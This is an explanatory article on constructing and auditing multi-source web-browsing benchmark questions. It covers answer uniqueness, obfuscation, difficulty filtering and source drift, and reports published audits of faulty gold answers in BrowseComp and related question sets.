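# Writing hard web-browsing questions that require combining several sources

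## What makes a browsing question more than a lookup

Web-browsing benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well AI agents find information online. An agent here is a language model that can search, open web pages and sometimes run code, over many steps, before answering. The questions are hard to write because the writer wants one that no single search or page will answer, but also wants to be certain that the recorded answer is right.

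Given a question, an agent writes out some reasoning about what to look for, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results and reasons again. Then it opens a page, tries another query or answers. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, built their agents around this loop and counted each agent's calls to its search tool as a rough measure of effort. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, gave their agents two tools, one for keyword searches and one for fetching page content. With these, one model needed an average of 35 calls for each question it got right on BrowseComp, the 2025 OpenAI benchmark that most later ones are modeled on.

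### Lookup and synthesis

"In what year did the lighthouse in Port Ansel, an invented town, open?" is a lookup question, because one page about the lighthouse answers it. A synthesis question can be answered only by combining facts from several pages, which may involve linking, filtering, comparing or calculating. An example is "Which other lighthouse did the same engineer complete in the year the railway reached the engineer's birthplace?" The agent has to find the engineer's name on the lighthouse page, the birthplace in a biography and the year in a railway history, then check that year against a list of the engineer's works.

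Whether a question is a lookup depends on what is on the web. If a local historian has written a page about the coincidence of lighthouse and railway, the second question is a lookup, and its writer may never find out. Benchmark builders therefore test for this. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, typed their questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results contained the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark about recent events, had a stricter rule that the answer must not appear in the first three pages of results for the question or any trivial rewording of it.

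A question can have an obscure answer and still be a lookup. One of GAIA's easiest questions is about the number of patients in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. Few people know the number, but a single page gives it.

### Two shapes of question

In a multi-hop question, the agent needs each finding to search for the next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about the year Napoleon occupied a city. The question identifies the city only as the place where a woman died, and the woman only as the mother of whoever brought Louis XVI style to the court. The chain runs from Marie Antoinette to Maria Theresa to Vienna to 1805. The final search must include "Vienna", which isn't in the question, so the agent can't run it until it has done the earlier steps.

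A parallel-constraint question describes one item by several independent conditions that don't have to be resolved in a fixed order, and the answer must meet all of them. Zeng and colleagues reproduce one from BrowseComp about a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a much later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Each clue alone fits many games or leads to pages that don't mention the other clues. Searching for all the clues at once mostly returns pages that match a few of the words. The agent has to gather candidates that satisfy one clue and eliminate those that fail another.

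A question with several clues is more than a lookup only if every clue is needed. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), an early question set built from Wikipedia, includes a question about which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra". The question has two conditions, but the nickname alone is nearly enough to find the answer.

### Finding is hard, checking is easier

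Benchmarks of this kind use questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The video game may take hours to find, but a few searches will show whether a proposed title fits. Jason Wei, BrowseComp's lead author, gives Sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Two years earlier, Mialon and colleagues had made a similar comparison to proof of work, in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution others can easily confirm.

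Zeng and colleagues compared how many tool calls the same models made, on average, to find an answer and to check a proposed one.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, finding | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking one is wide on BrowseComp. It is nearly absent for two of the three models on GAIA, whose questions take less searching. If anything, the BrowseComp figures understate the gap, because they measure the effort of reaching any answer, right or wrong. GLM-4.5's first answer was right only 19 to 27% of the time, depending on how hard the researchers pushed it to keep looking. The gap was also useful in practice. About 560 extra calls for more searching raised GLM-4.5's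 accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%, while about 100 extra calls for checking the answers it already had raised it to 45%.

Finding the answer is slow for people too. In a test for *LiveBrowseComp*, human searchers had to spend at least two hours on a BrowseComp question before giving up, and they solved about 30% of the questions.

Much of the trouble in later benchmarks comes from the difficulty of confirming answer uniqueness, the property that exactly one answer satisfies the question as worded. If a question sets *n* conditions, confirming that a proposed answer *a* fits takes *n* checks. Confirming that *a* is the only answer means showing that every other candidate fails at least one condition, and nobody has a list of every other candidate. Similarly, a filled-in Sudoku grid takes a minute to check, but showing that the puzzle has no second solution means working through the puzzle. Zeng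 and colleagues themselves mention a task that reverses the asymmetry, since writing a program can be easy while confirming that it has no security holes is very hard. Answer uniqueness is hard to confirm for the same reason, because it also requires showing that something doesn't exist.

Multi-hop questions are less likely to have more than one correct answer when each link has only one possible value, such as Marie Antoinette's mother. If a question instead sets several parallel constraints on a video game, every video game is a candidate. Zhao and colleagues asked professional annotators to confirm that each question in their finished set had only one answer. The annotators confirmed this for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they searched thoroughly and found no other answer, but could not rule one out.

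### How a question gets made

Writers usually exploit the asymmetry through answer-first construction, in which they pick the answer and then write a question that leads to it. The writer of the Port Ansel question would start from the second lighthouse and work back, so they would never have to do the search that the agent faces. Graders then score the agent against the chosen answer, which is called the gold answer.

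The next step is obfuscation, which means replacing a name, date or place with a vaguer description so that nobody can search for it directly. For example, "the lighthouse at Port Ansel" might become "a lighthouse on a northern harbour". Each change makes the search longer but also increases the number of possible matches.

A difficulty filter then discards questions that chosen models already answer correctly. One such filter is the closed-book test, which checks whether a model can answer from memory, without a search tool.

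Finally, a benchmark needs a way to mark agents' answers. GAIA uses a program that standardizes the format of the answers and then compares them as text. Most later benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether an agent's answer matches the gold answer even if the wording differs. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compared such a judge with human graders and found that they agreed 96% of the time. But because the judge only compares answers, it will mark a right answer as wrong if the gold answer is wrong.

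All of this assumes the question has a short factual answer. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "deep search" and distinguishes them from "deep research", where the agent writes an open-ended report and no single text is the correct response.

### The predecessors

Questions that require several documents predate browsing agents. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues picked pairs of hyperlinked opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and paid crowd workers to write questions that needed both. Their example asks when Radiohead's singer was born, with Thom Yorke as the "bridge" between the two paragraphs. They collected 112,779 questions and applied an early difficulty filter. Their baseline model confidently and correctly answered 60% of the multi-hop questions. Those went into the training data, and only the remaining hard ones could enter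 the test sets.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, replaced the crowd workers with templates. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, draws on Wikidata, a knowledge graph (a database of entities joined by labelled links). One link runs from the film *La La Land* to its distributor, Summit Entertainment, and another from Summit to its founder, Bernd Eichinger. Together they give the question of who founded the company that distributed the film. The method yielded 192,606 questions and allowed some automatic checks. The first article had to mention the distributor but not the founder, so that it couldn't answer the question alone, and the researchers discarded cases where the database contained more than one correct answer.

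These questions often didn't need several steps. Trivedi and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The intended first step is to identify Kurt Vonnegut. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mentioned only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model could answer correctly without that step.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, then working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, adding steps doesn't change *r*, so a longer chain makes the shortcut relatively more effective. With *p* at 0.8 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 41% of the time, which is less often than a shortcut that works half the time.

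MuSiQue contains about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, built from existing single-step questions. Two questions were joined only if a trained model could not answer the second once the first answer was blanked out wherever it appeared there. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed this test. The best model scored 28 points below people on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with a gap of under four points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

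In all three sets, the model mostly worked from a few paragraphs that the researchers supplied. GAIA supplies no such paragraphs, so an assistant has to answer its 466 questions using the open web, including sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv, and sometimes an image or spreadsheet that comes with the question. People took 6 to 17 minutes per question and got 92% right, while GPT-4 with plugins got 15% right. The questions were difficult because they required completing a sequence of easy steps without a mistake.

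Krishna and colleagues built FRAMES, a benchmark of 824 questions that each draw on between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% correctly with no retrieval, 66% when it could search in several rounds, and 72.9% when the researchers gave it every article it needed. Around 80% of the errors it still made with every article in hand were on questions involving arithmetic, tables or a final conversion of the answer, so searching was only part of what made FRAMES hard.

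Models outgrew these sets for several reasons. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-BrowseComp* that the older question sets fixed the sources in advance or allowed only a few short turns, which is too little to challenge a current model. Even in FRAMES, about 71% of the questions need just two or three articles. Models also improved quickly on GAIA, and by late 2025 Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 66% for an openly available model. Models had also come to know more. In tests without search for *LiveBrowseComp*, which covered GAIA, BrowseComp and two other benchmarks, models answered between 20% and 62% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries.

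### Four requirements at once

A question writer must therefore ensure that the gold answer is correct, that it is the only correct answer, that it will stay correct, and that the question is hard for the reason the writer intended.

Correctness is hard to ensure even when the writer starts from the answer. When Krishna and colleagues first tried having a language model write their questions, more than 30% of the output contained invented questions or answers, so they turned to human writers. People also make mistakes, especially by writing questions that can be read in more than one way. Mialon and colleagues had two further annotators answer every GAIA question independently, and only 68% of the questions needed no changes; the rest had to be fixed or removed. Although the questions take minutes to answer, each took about two hours of annotator time to produce, including the checking.

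A question can go out of date because the web keeps changing. Krishna and colleagues rechecked their questions three months after collecting them and removed 5.5% because the answers were no longer true. They also wrote dates into questions, so that "the holders of the World Cup" became the holders as of August 1, 2024. A page can also change when the fact doesn't, which is why some GAIA questions specify which version of a page to use.

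The last requirement is the easiest to miss, because a score doesn't show what caused it. *LiveBrowseComp* took a searchable collection of documents for BrowseComp questions and removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models that could search only the remaining irrelevant or misleading pages averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no search tool. The team's explanation is that agents often guess from memory, search for confirmation, and lose their way when they find none. The team also wrote new questions that each depend on a fact less than 90 days old, and models scored below 2% on these without search. With search, every model scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved the two sets at almost the same rate. This is decent evidence that part of the BrowseComp scores came from memory.

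These requirements conflict. Vaguer clues make a question harder, but they also make it less certain that only one answer fits. Filtering for difficulty causes a worse problem. It keeps the questions that models fail, and models reliably fail questions with a wrong gold answer because correct responses are marked wrong. Stricter filtering therefore probably leaves a larger share of these faulty questions, unless someone checks them another way.

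## A worked example with Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub

The conflict between making a question hard and keeping its answer certain appears even in a single question. The example here is an illustration written for this text, not a question from a benchmark. It draws on Wikipedia, arXiv (where researchers post papers, often before peer review) and GitHub (where programmers store and publish code). It is about XGBoost, a free software library that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. XGBoost has a Wikipedia article, an arXiv paper and a public GitHub repository.

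### From an answer to a draft

In answer-first construction, the writer starts by finding an exact fact that won't change. Software releases contain many such facts. XGBoost's developers give each finished version a tag, a label marking a particular state of the code, and publish notes on what is new. According to XGBoost's *Releases*, version 2.0.0 came out on September 12, 2023 and added a setting called `max_cached_hist_node`, which limits how many histograms (summaries of the data, used in building the trees) the library keeps in memory. The setting's name is a convenient gold answer because a program can compare it letter by letter.

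"Which parameter did XGBoost 2.0.0 add to limit the histograms it keeps in memory?" is a lookup question. To bring in the other two sources, the writer replaces the library's name with facts about it. Wikipedia's article traces XGBoost to a research project at the University of Washington, and the repository's front page confirms this. The paper supplies a number. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, looked at the 29 winning solutions that the contest website Kaggle published on its blog during 2015, and found that 17 had used the library. With the names obscured, the draft reads:

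> A software library began as a research project at a university on the US west coast. According to the paper that introduced it, 17 of 29 winning solutions to data-science contests in one year used the library. Which parameter did version 2.0.0 add to limit the histograms that the library keeps in memory?

The words "that introduced it" rule out a 2018 arXiv paper about running the library on graphics processors. Its title also has "XGBoost" before the colon, so "the XGBoost paper" could mean either one.

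### Testing the draft

To find out whether each source is necessary, the writer deletes one clue at a time and checks whether the question still has a single answer. The university clue is unnecessary. Many libraries began at west-coast universities, but only one has the 17-of-29 figure in its paper. The last sentence may even be enough by itself, since a search for "2.0.0", "parameter" and "histograms" could well bring up the release notes. The agent would then need neither Wikipedia nor the paper, so the draft is probably a lookup question rather than a synthesis question.

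It does better on answer uniqueness. The notes for version 2.0.0 describe at least six new parameters, and only one of them limits the stored histograms. A vaguer description, such as "a parameter that controls how the library uses hardware", would also fit `device`, which selects the processor. Similarly, "an open-source library for gradient boosting" describes XGBoost but also its rivals LightGBM and CatBoost. A person can check these cases by hand because the lists of candidates are short. For longer lists, some teams use programs to search for rival answers.

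The answer also won't change over time, because later releases of XGBoost can't alter what version 2.0.0 added. If the question had asked about the newest version, two agents could have read different pages and given different answers, each with a source. In late 2026, the information box in XGBoost's Wikipedia article still gave 3.0.0 as the stable release, although Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of xgboost* lists 3.0.1 after it.

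The draft probably fails the closed-book test. XGBoost is famous, and Chen and Guestrin report that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDDCup, a major contest, used it. A model trained on a lot of text about machine learning has probably seen the 17-of-29 figure. It may also be able to name the parameter, since the name appears wherever people discuss the setting. This is only a prediction, because no model has attempted the draft. But even a model that can identify the library and not the parameter has only one page left to find.

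### Rewriting it around a less known library

ELKI, a Java library for data mining, is much less famous. RepositoryStats' *elki-project / elki* page gives it 808 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users attach to projects they like. Ecosyste.ms counted 27,285 for XGBoost, about 34 times as many. ELKI also makes it easier to write a multi-hop question, because its developers pair releases with papers in ELKI's *Publications*. A first attempt might be:

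> A computer scientist's doctoral thesis was runner-up for a data-mining dissertation award in 2009. In 2019 the scientist and one co-author posted a preprint about a single release of a software library. Which Maven group ID did the library's next release use?

Wikipedia's article on the data-mining researcher Arthur Zimek mentions the award. Erich Schubert and Zimek wrote an arXiv paper about ELKI 0.7.5, a release called "Heidelberg". ELKI's *Release History* lists the next version as 0.8.0, from October 2022. Java programmers use Maven to download libraries, and Maven labels each library's publisher with a group ID. The ELKI project gives its group ID as `io.github.elki-project`.

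Here the agent needs each finding for the next search, yet there are still ways around the paper. Version 0.8.0 is both the release after the one in the paper and the newest release, so the front page of ELKI's repository shows the same group ID. An agent that works out the library and copies the label from there will be right without knowing which release the paper is about. The label is also easy to guess, because many projects on GitHub use "io.github" followed by their account name. And the year 2019 gives away the release by its date. A better version closes most of these gaps:

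> A computer scientist's doctoral thesis was runner-up for a data-mining dissertation award in 2009. The scientist and one co-author later posted a preprint about a single release of a software library. Which Maven group ID did that release use?

The gold answer is now `de.lmu.ifi.dbs.elki`. It appears in the release notes for ELKI 0.7.5, along with a warning that the next release would change it. An agent that copies the current name gets the question wrong. Even without the year, "one co-author" is enough to identify the paper, because the version 0.7 paper has six authors and the version 0.8.0 paper has one.

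The award may have had more than one runner-up in 2009, so the writer should check the preprints of everyone on that year's list, which is tedious but finite. The question may also fail the closed-book test, because programmers typed the old label into their code for years and a model may have learned it from that code. An agent that knows both labels can also skip the paper and guess, with an even chance of being right. The writer would have to put the question to several models without search, several times each, before trusting it.

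Mistakes in the gold answer are also harder to catch when the subject is obscure. Many people who don't work on XGBoost have written about it, so someone would probably notice a mistake. For ELKI's group ID, the release notes, the repository and the release history all come from the same few developers.

### How the three sources change

A question can pass every test on the day it is written and fail a year later. How that happens depends on the source.

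| Source | What can change | What the writer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Anyone can edit the text or the information box | The link to one dated revision |
| arXiv paper | The authors can post a new version | The version number, such as v2 |
| GitHub repository | Developers add commits (saved changes) and can move tags | The tag and the commit it points to |
| Stars, commits or citations | The count moves without anyone editing a page | The date and a saved copy, or a different answer |

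Wikipedia keeps an article's past revisions, so a writer can show what it said on a given day. But an agent that opens the article sees the current text, which may be wrong or out of date, like the version number in XGBoost's infobox. Knowledge graphs such as Wikidata also go out of date.

An arXiv paper changes less often, and each revision has a version number. Shi, Cao and colleagues (2025) posted *TaskCraft*, a paper about generating questions automatically, on June 11, 2025 and a second version six days later. A conference version followed in 2026. A question about a figure in "the TaskCraft paper" could therefore have more than one correct answer, depending on which version the agent opens.

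In a repository, a commit is the safest thing to cite because its identifier is calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different one. A tag is only a name that points to a commit. Under XGBoost's release policy, developers tag each release, and on GitHub the tag for version 1.6.0 points to commit `f75c007`. A release date can also be ambiguous. A copy of XGBoost's *Releases* lists 1.6.0 at 04:02 on April 16, 2022. If that is universal time, it was still the evening of April 15 in Seattle, so a question about the day of release would need a time zone.

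Counts are the worst choice for an answer. One saved copy of the XGBoost repository's front page showed 7,836 commits, a number that goes out of date with the next commit. Commit counts also don't measure popularity. ELKI has 10,478 commits, more than XGBoost, but a much smaller following.

Recording the version (version pinning) lets a checker reconstruct where the gold answer came from, but it doesn't help an agent on the live web, which can't see the writer's notes. If the answer depends on the version, the writer also has to include it in the question, which gives the agent a clue. For example, "Version 2.0.0" keeps the XGBoost question stable but makes the release notes easier to find.

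### WebArxiv and the tasks that didn't survive

Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) took a different approach with WebArxiv, a benchmark set entirely on arXiv. They saved copies of the site's pages for agents to browse instead of the live site. This keeps the pages from changing, but the team still had to deal with tasks whose answers depended on the day.

Experts wrote 20 sample tasks in each of six categories, and GPT-4o expanded them to 1,000. A program compared the tasks in pairs and removed those too similar in meaning. The researchers then read the rest and removed tasks that annotators could not answer reliably, tasks with more than one right answer, and tasks whose answers would change.

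| Category | Generated | Near-duplicates | Could not annotate | Expired | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website information | 100 | 34 | 5 | 6 | 55 |
| Rules and accounts | 100 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 55 |
| Finding papers | 200 | 31 | 7 | 62 | 100 |
| Advanced search | 200 | 51 | 11 | 38 | 100 |
| Details inside papers | 200 | 28 | 32 | 40 | 100 |
| Comparing papers | 200 | 44 | 38 | 18 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 98 | 167 | 510 |

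Almost half the tasks were lost, for reasons that differed by category. Tasks about finding papers expired most often, at 31%, presumably because new papers keep changing what a search returns. Tasks that compare papers expired much less often, but annotators could not settle 19% of them, against 3.5% of the tasks about finding papers. So on arXiv, annotators had the most trouble establishing answers to the tasks closest to synthesis questions. The exact shares may partly reflect quotas the team was working toward, since four categories ended at exactly 100 tasks and two at exactly 55.

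Five annotators with PhD-level training, all familiar with arXiv, then worked through the 510 tasks and recorded every click. They checked one another's work, and the answer they agreed on became the gold answer. Comparing papers took them an average of 16.1 steps per task, while finding website information took 4.9. In the main test of agents built on models from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score, 47.6%, but no agent scored above 22.3% on comparing papers. The researchers then gave six of the models a memory that let them pick out useful earlier steps instead of seeing only the last few. With it, o1 reached 53.6% overall, and the best score on comparing papers, by Gemini 2.5, rose to 28.7%. Part of the shortfall comes from the marking, because WebArxiv accepts only exact matches. Sun and colleagues found that this penalized correct answers that were worded differently,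 especially on questions about arXiv's policies.

Saved pages would also protect the ELKI question, but only if the writer saved the relevant pages from all three sites. The agent would then search a small collection that the writer chose to contain the answer, which is easier than searching the web.

### Question sets that mix sources

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, come closest to the mix of sites in the worked example. They started from a list of informative websites that included arXiv, GitHub and Wikipedia, followed links from each site's main page to the pages below it, and had GPT-4o write particular types of question from what they collected, such as questions that count things or need several hops. Because the collection starts from one site at a time, a question may well combine several pages of a single site, which is less than the ELKI question requires. *Needle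 in the Web* (2025) covers seven sites, including arXiv, but each of its queries gives three facts that should lead to one page, so no question combines sources.

Wu and colleagues wrote their questions to train an agent, so a question with a wrong gold answer usually does little harm. During part of the training, the agent attempts each question several times, and the method skips any question the agent gets right every time or wrong every time. A question with a wrong gold answer usually falls into the second group. In a benchmark, it would stay in and count as a hard question.

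The conference version of *TaskCraft*, by Shi, Cao and colleagues (2026), describes a larger set of about 41,000 tasks, also mainly for training. Their source material was 75% web pages (mostly recent news), 15% images from financial reports and research papers, and 10% PDFs of financial and academic documents. They sort it by file type and subject, so they give no figure for Wikipedia or GitHub.

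Their method resembles the worked example. A language model picks a fact from a document and writes a simple question about it that names the document. The question is kept only if an agent with tools can answer it in a few steps and a model without tools can't, so the closed-book test comes at the start. To make the question harder, an agent searches for information that leads to the document's name, and a model replaces the name with a description. In one of their examples, "Who directed *Interstellar*?" becomes a question about the director of the science fiction film released on November 7, 2014. Language models check the longer version by reading it, and no agent has to solve it again. This saves a lot of computing but can miss rival answers. The description in this example also fits *Big Hero 6*, Disney's film about a boy and a robot, which opened in American cinemas on the same day.

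Reviewers checked a sample of 60 simple questions and 48 extended ones. Of the simple questions, 95% had accurate answers, 83.3% had a single answer, and 11.7% gave away information they shouldn't have. The reviewers judged 82.3% of the extensions valid. If the two kinds of fault are independent, about 69% of questions extended once would have both a single original answer and a valid extension. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

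The questions still worked well for training. Shi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 7,500 older multi-hop questions and another on 5,000 of those plus 2,500 from TaskCraft. The first scored 42.7% on GAIA and the second scored 60.2%.

*WebAggregator* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on what the agent does with pages after finding them. An agent starts from one page, explores others and then writes a question that requires some operation on what it found, such as filtering a list or calculating a correlation. The researchers instruct it not to rely only on Wikipedia or simple searches, and to use details from at least five to eight pages. This produced 9,883 questions from 54,064 web addresses. They group the questions into 12 subject domains but don't break them down by website, so it is unclear how many combine an encyclopedia, a paper and a repository.

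A second agent checked the questions against their sources and removed 11.72%, but that wasn't enough for a benchmark. When three annotators reviewed 200 of the questions to make a test set, they found that many were well constructed but lacked a unique answer. One of the team's own examples of a question type has this problem. It asks for the standard deviation of the playoff win percentages of all Cleveland Cavaliers head coaches who have won a playoff game with the team. It gives no date, so the answer changes whenever the current coach plays another playoff game. It also doesn't specify whether to use the population or the sample formula for standard deviation, and the two give different results.

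The annotators solved the questions, compared their interpretation with that of an agent built on GPT-4.1, added conditions where the wording was ambiguous, and repeated the process. They were also told to make the questions harder. Finally, people answered each question independently, and the team dropped questions where their answers differed from the recorded one. Of the 159 questions left, 155 had matching answers. The annotators found the other four too difficult to finish but had checked their sources. The work took about three hours per question, even though a machine had written the first version. Wang and colleagues say that ambiguity may be tolerable in training questions but not in test questions.

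On the finished test set, GPT-5 scored 28.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 28.3%. Models without tools scored below 7%, so memory was little help. Claude opened every page it needed in 38 attempts, but answered only 42.1% of those correctly. The mistakes the team found in such attempts included unsupported assumptions and numbers rounded too early. A writer can therefore make a question harder by requiring more work on the evidence, without making the clues vaguer. The calculation then needs to be worded as exactly as the clues, as the Cavaliers question shows.

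## BrowseComp and what people found when they rechecked it

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 as 1,266 questions with gold answers, but without the pages that support those answers. Anyone rechecking it therefore had no list of sources to open, unlike the annotators who reviewed WebAggregator's test questions. Other research groups have since rebuilt much of the missing evidence and found mistakes along the way. Their work gives a rough idea of how many faults survive in a large question set that people wrote and checked with care.

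BrowseComp's writers chose each answer first, then wrote a question for it. Zhao and colleagues, who built the LoHoSearch benchmark in response to BrowseComp, describe the writers as experts in their fields. The questions went through several rounds of checking and a filter against existing models. OpenAI intended each question to have one short, indisputable answer.

One sample parallel-constraint question describes a fictional character who occasionally speaks to the audience, is known for humor and has a backstory involving help from selfless ascetics. The character had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes that ran sometime between the 1960s and the 1980s. Other questions add a chain. In one, a book from the 2010s competed for an award that dates from the 2000s. In the year the book came out, the award went to a different book, whose author was born in the city where the first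 book's author grew up. The agent has to say where the first book's author was born.

### Rebuilding the missing evidence

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts BrowseComp so that agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. On the live web, a better score may come from a better model, a better search engine or a change in what is online. A fixed collection rules out the last two if every agent uses the same search tool. But the collection has to include a page for every clue, so the team first had to find those pages.

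They gave each question and its gold answer to o3, an OpenAI model, and let it search the web. It had to fill in a table listing each clue from the question, the address of a page that supports it, and the supporting passage. Checking a given answer is easier than finding one, but o3 still produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, either because it got the format wrong or because it had too little confidence to respond.

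A program then tried to download the pages. It failed to get one or more pages for 137 questions, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. The team dropped these questions because a single missing page can leave a clue without support.

Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005 using o3's table, with the text of each page in place of its address. They judged whether the documents justified each clue and had to mark the exact passage that did, which made it harder to approve a page after a quick glance. They also judged whether the clues and evidence together would let a person answer the whole question. If a question described someone by five characteristics, for example, the documents had to confirm all five.

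When a table failed either test, the student had to revise the clues and search the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. The students also marked which documents contained the answer, even if the answer wasn't there word for word. For example, if the answer was that a researcher had published seven papers, a web page listing them counted.

| Stage | Questions dropped | Questions left |
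|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 looks for evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| A program downloads the pages | 137 | 1,005 |
| Students check the evidence | 175 | 830 |

The students spent more than 400 hours on this, or about 24 minutes per question. That is far less than the hours people spent looking for BrowseComp answers in the *LiveBrowseComp* test, but o3 had already done part of the students' work.

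To measure quality, the team had students recheck samples of one another's work. The students agreed more than 80% of the time on average, so a fair number of decisions could still be wrong in both directions.

A more basic limit is that neither test involves looking for a second correct answer. Both o3 and the students started from the gold answer and looked for support, so a question with two correct answers would pass as easily as a question with one.

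### Why 436 missing questions are not 436 wrong ones

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out 436 of the original questions, about a third, but this is not an error rate. No student looked at 261 of them, because o3 or the download program had already failed. Those failures don't show that the questions were flawed. A badly formatted table or an invented web address is o3's mistake, and a site that blocks automatic downloads may still hold good evidence.

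The students' 175 rejections are more informative but still mixed. The most common reason was that o3's documents failed the tests and the student couldn't find better ones with reasonable effort. Twenty minutes may not be enough to find an obscure page, even for someone who knows the answer, and some pages may have gone offline since the writer used them.

The missing third of the questions is also unlikely to be random. Those questions probably depend more often on obscure pages and on sites that are hard to download, so BrowseComp-Plus is probably somewhat easier than BrowseComp. It should also contain fewer mistakes.

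Some of the removed questions did have faults. In one, the agent had to name a book whose author later returned to acting. The gold answer is a real book, but the person who returned to acting is someone else with the same name as its author. The question writer had apparently combined two people's biographies. This mistake can happen even if every page is accurate, because it comes from assuming that two pages are about the same person.

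Thirteen questions had ambiguous or non-unique answers. One asked for the username of the person who wrote a certain story on an internet forum. The gold answer was correct, but the forum credited the story to three usernames. A judge that compares answers with the gold answer would mark the other two wrong. The real number of such questions is probably higher than 13, since nobody searched systematically for other correct answers.

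Another 42 questions require an agent to look up distances in Google Maps, often several times per question. Chen and colleagues removed them from their document-based benchmark because few documents give the distance between two arbitrary places, and a saved copy of a map doesn't support new searches. These questions may be fine for an agent that can use Google Maps.

### What the fixed collection made measurable

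A collection that held only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so the team added pages that look relevant but don't help. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each of those and downloaded up to 100 results per search. After they removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents. Each question has about 76 distracting documents and about six that support its clues, including about three that contain the answer.

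The team then tested whether these were lookup questions by using each full question as a search query and counting what share of its supporting documents appeared in the top five results. A standard keyword search found 1.2% of them. The best tool they tried, which compares texts by meaning, found 14.5%. Few of the questions are therefore likely to be lookups in this collection.

They also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to find the documents by keyword search and 35.4% with the better search tool. Annotators reviewed the roughly 54 questions it still missed and concluded that the documents were sufficient for each one. Almost all of BrowseComp's difficulty is therefore in the searching, whereas many FRAMES questions stayed hard even with every article provided.

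This is good evidence that the documents support the gold answers, but it isn't evidence that those answers are unique. The students had selected the documents to support one answer, and GPT-4.1 was given nothing that pointed to another.

The search tool made a large difference to every model's score. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with the better tool, while making slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the beginning of each. Tests on the live web mix these effects with differences between models.

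A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. To see whether this mattered, the team added general web pages to bring the total to about 9.8 million and retested two of the weakest models. With the better search tool, one model's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and the other's from 10.4% to 8.3%. The better tool still beat keyword search. It is unknown whether strong models would lose as much.

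### An audit that looked for second answers

In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did look for rival answers. They designed their method to help an agent choose among several answers it has produced. A model splits the question into conditions and searches for evidence on each. For every proposed answer, it labels each condition as supported, not found or contradicted, and the agent picks the answer with the most supported conditions. Because the labels also show which conditions an answer fails to meet, the researchers could use them to find faulty questions.

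They took a random sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, all of which had passed the students' tests, and looked for two warning signs. The first was that the model produced the gold answer but could not fully support it, which suggests a mistake in the question. The second was that two or more different answers had support for every condition in the question.

Two of the researchers then independently examined each flagged question. They had the gold answer, the model's other answers and all the labels, and they could search the web. They counted a question as faulty only if both agreed, and found ten faulty questions among the 200.

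| Fault | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is false or doubtful | 4 | A rapper's "debut mixtape" was a debut album |
| Several different answers fit | 3 | An author wrote two books about opium |
| The answer has several names | 3 | A field is called both "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens" |

One of the false conditions repeats the mistake about the actor. The question says the writer of an article about an animated film received the AIA Henry Adams Medal, a medal for architecture students, but the medal went to another person with the same name. Students had marked passages for every clue in this question, but a passage saying that someone with this name won the medal looks like support unless the reader checks whether it is the same person.

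Another question describes a mosque with an interior of more than 400,000 square feet, near a hospital founded after 1930. Some websites give the area as about 430,000 square feet, but Wikipedia's figure works out to about 248,000. The hospital existed before 1927. In a third question, a journalist leaves school "a year after" being admitted, but according to the source it was less than a year.

The researchers corrected the wording of all four questions and kept the gold answers. An agent can therefore still get the original versions right, but one that checks every condition has a reason to reject the gold answer.

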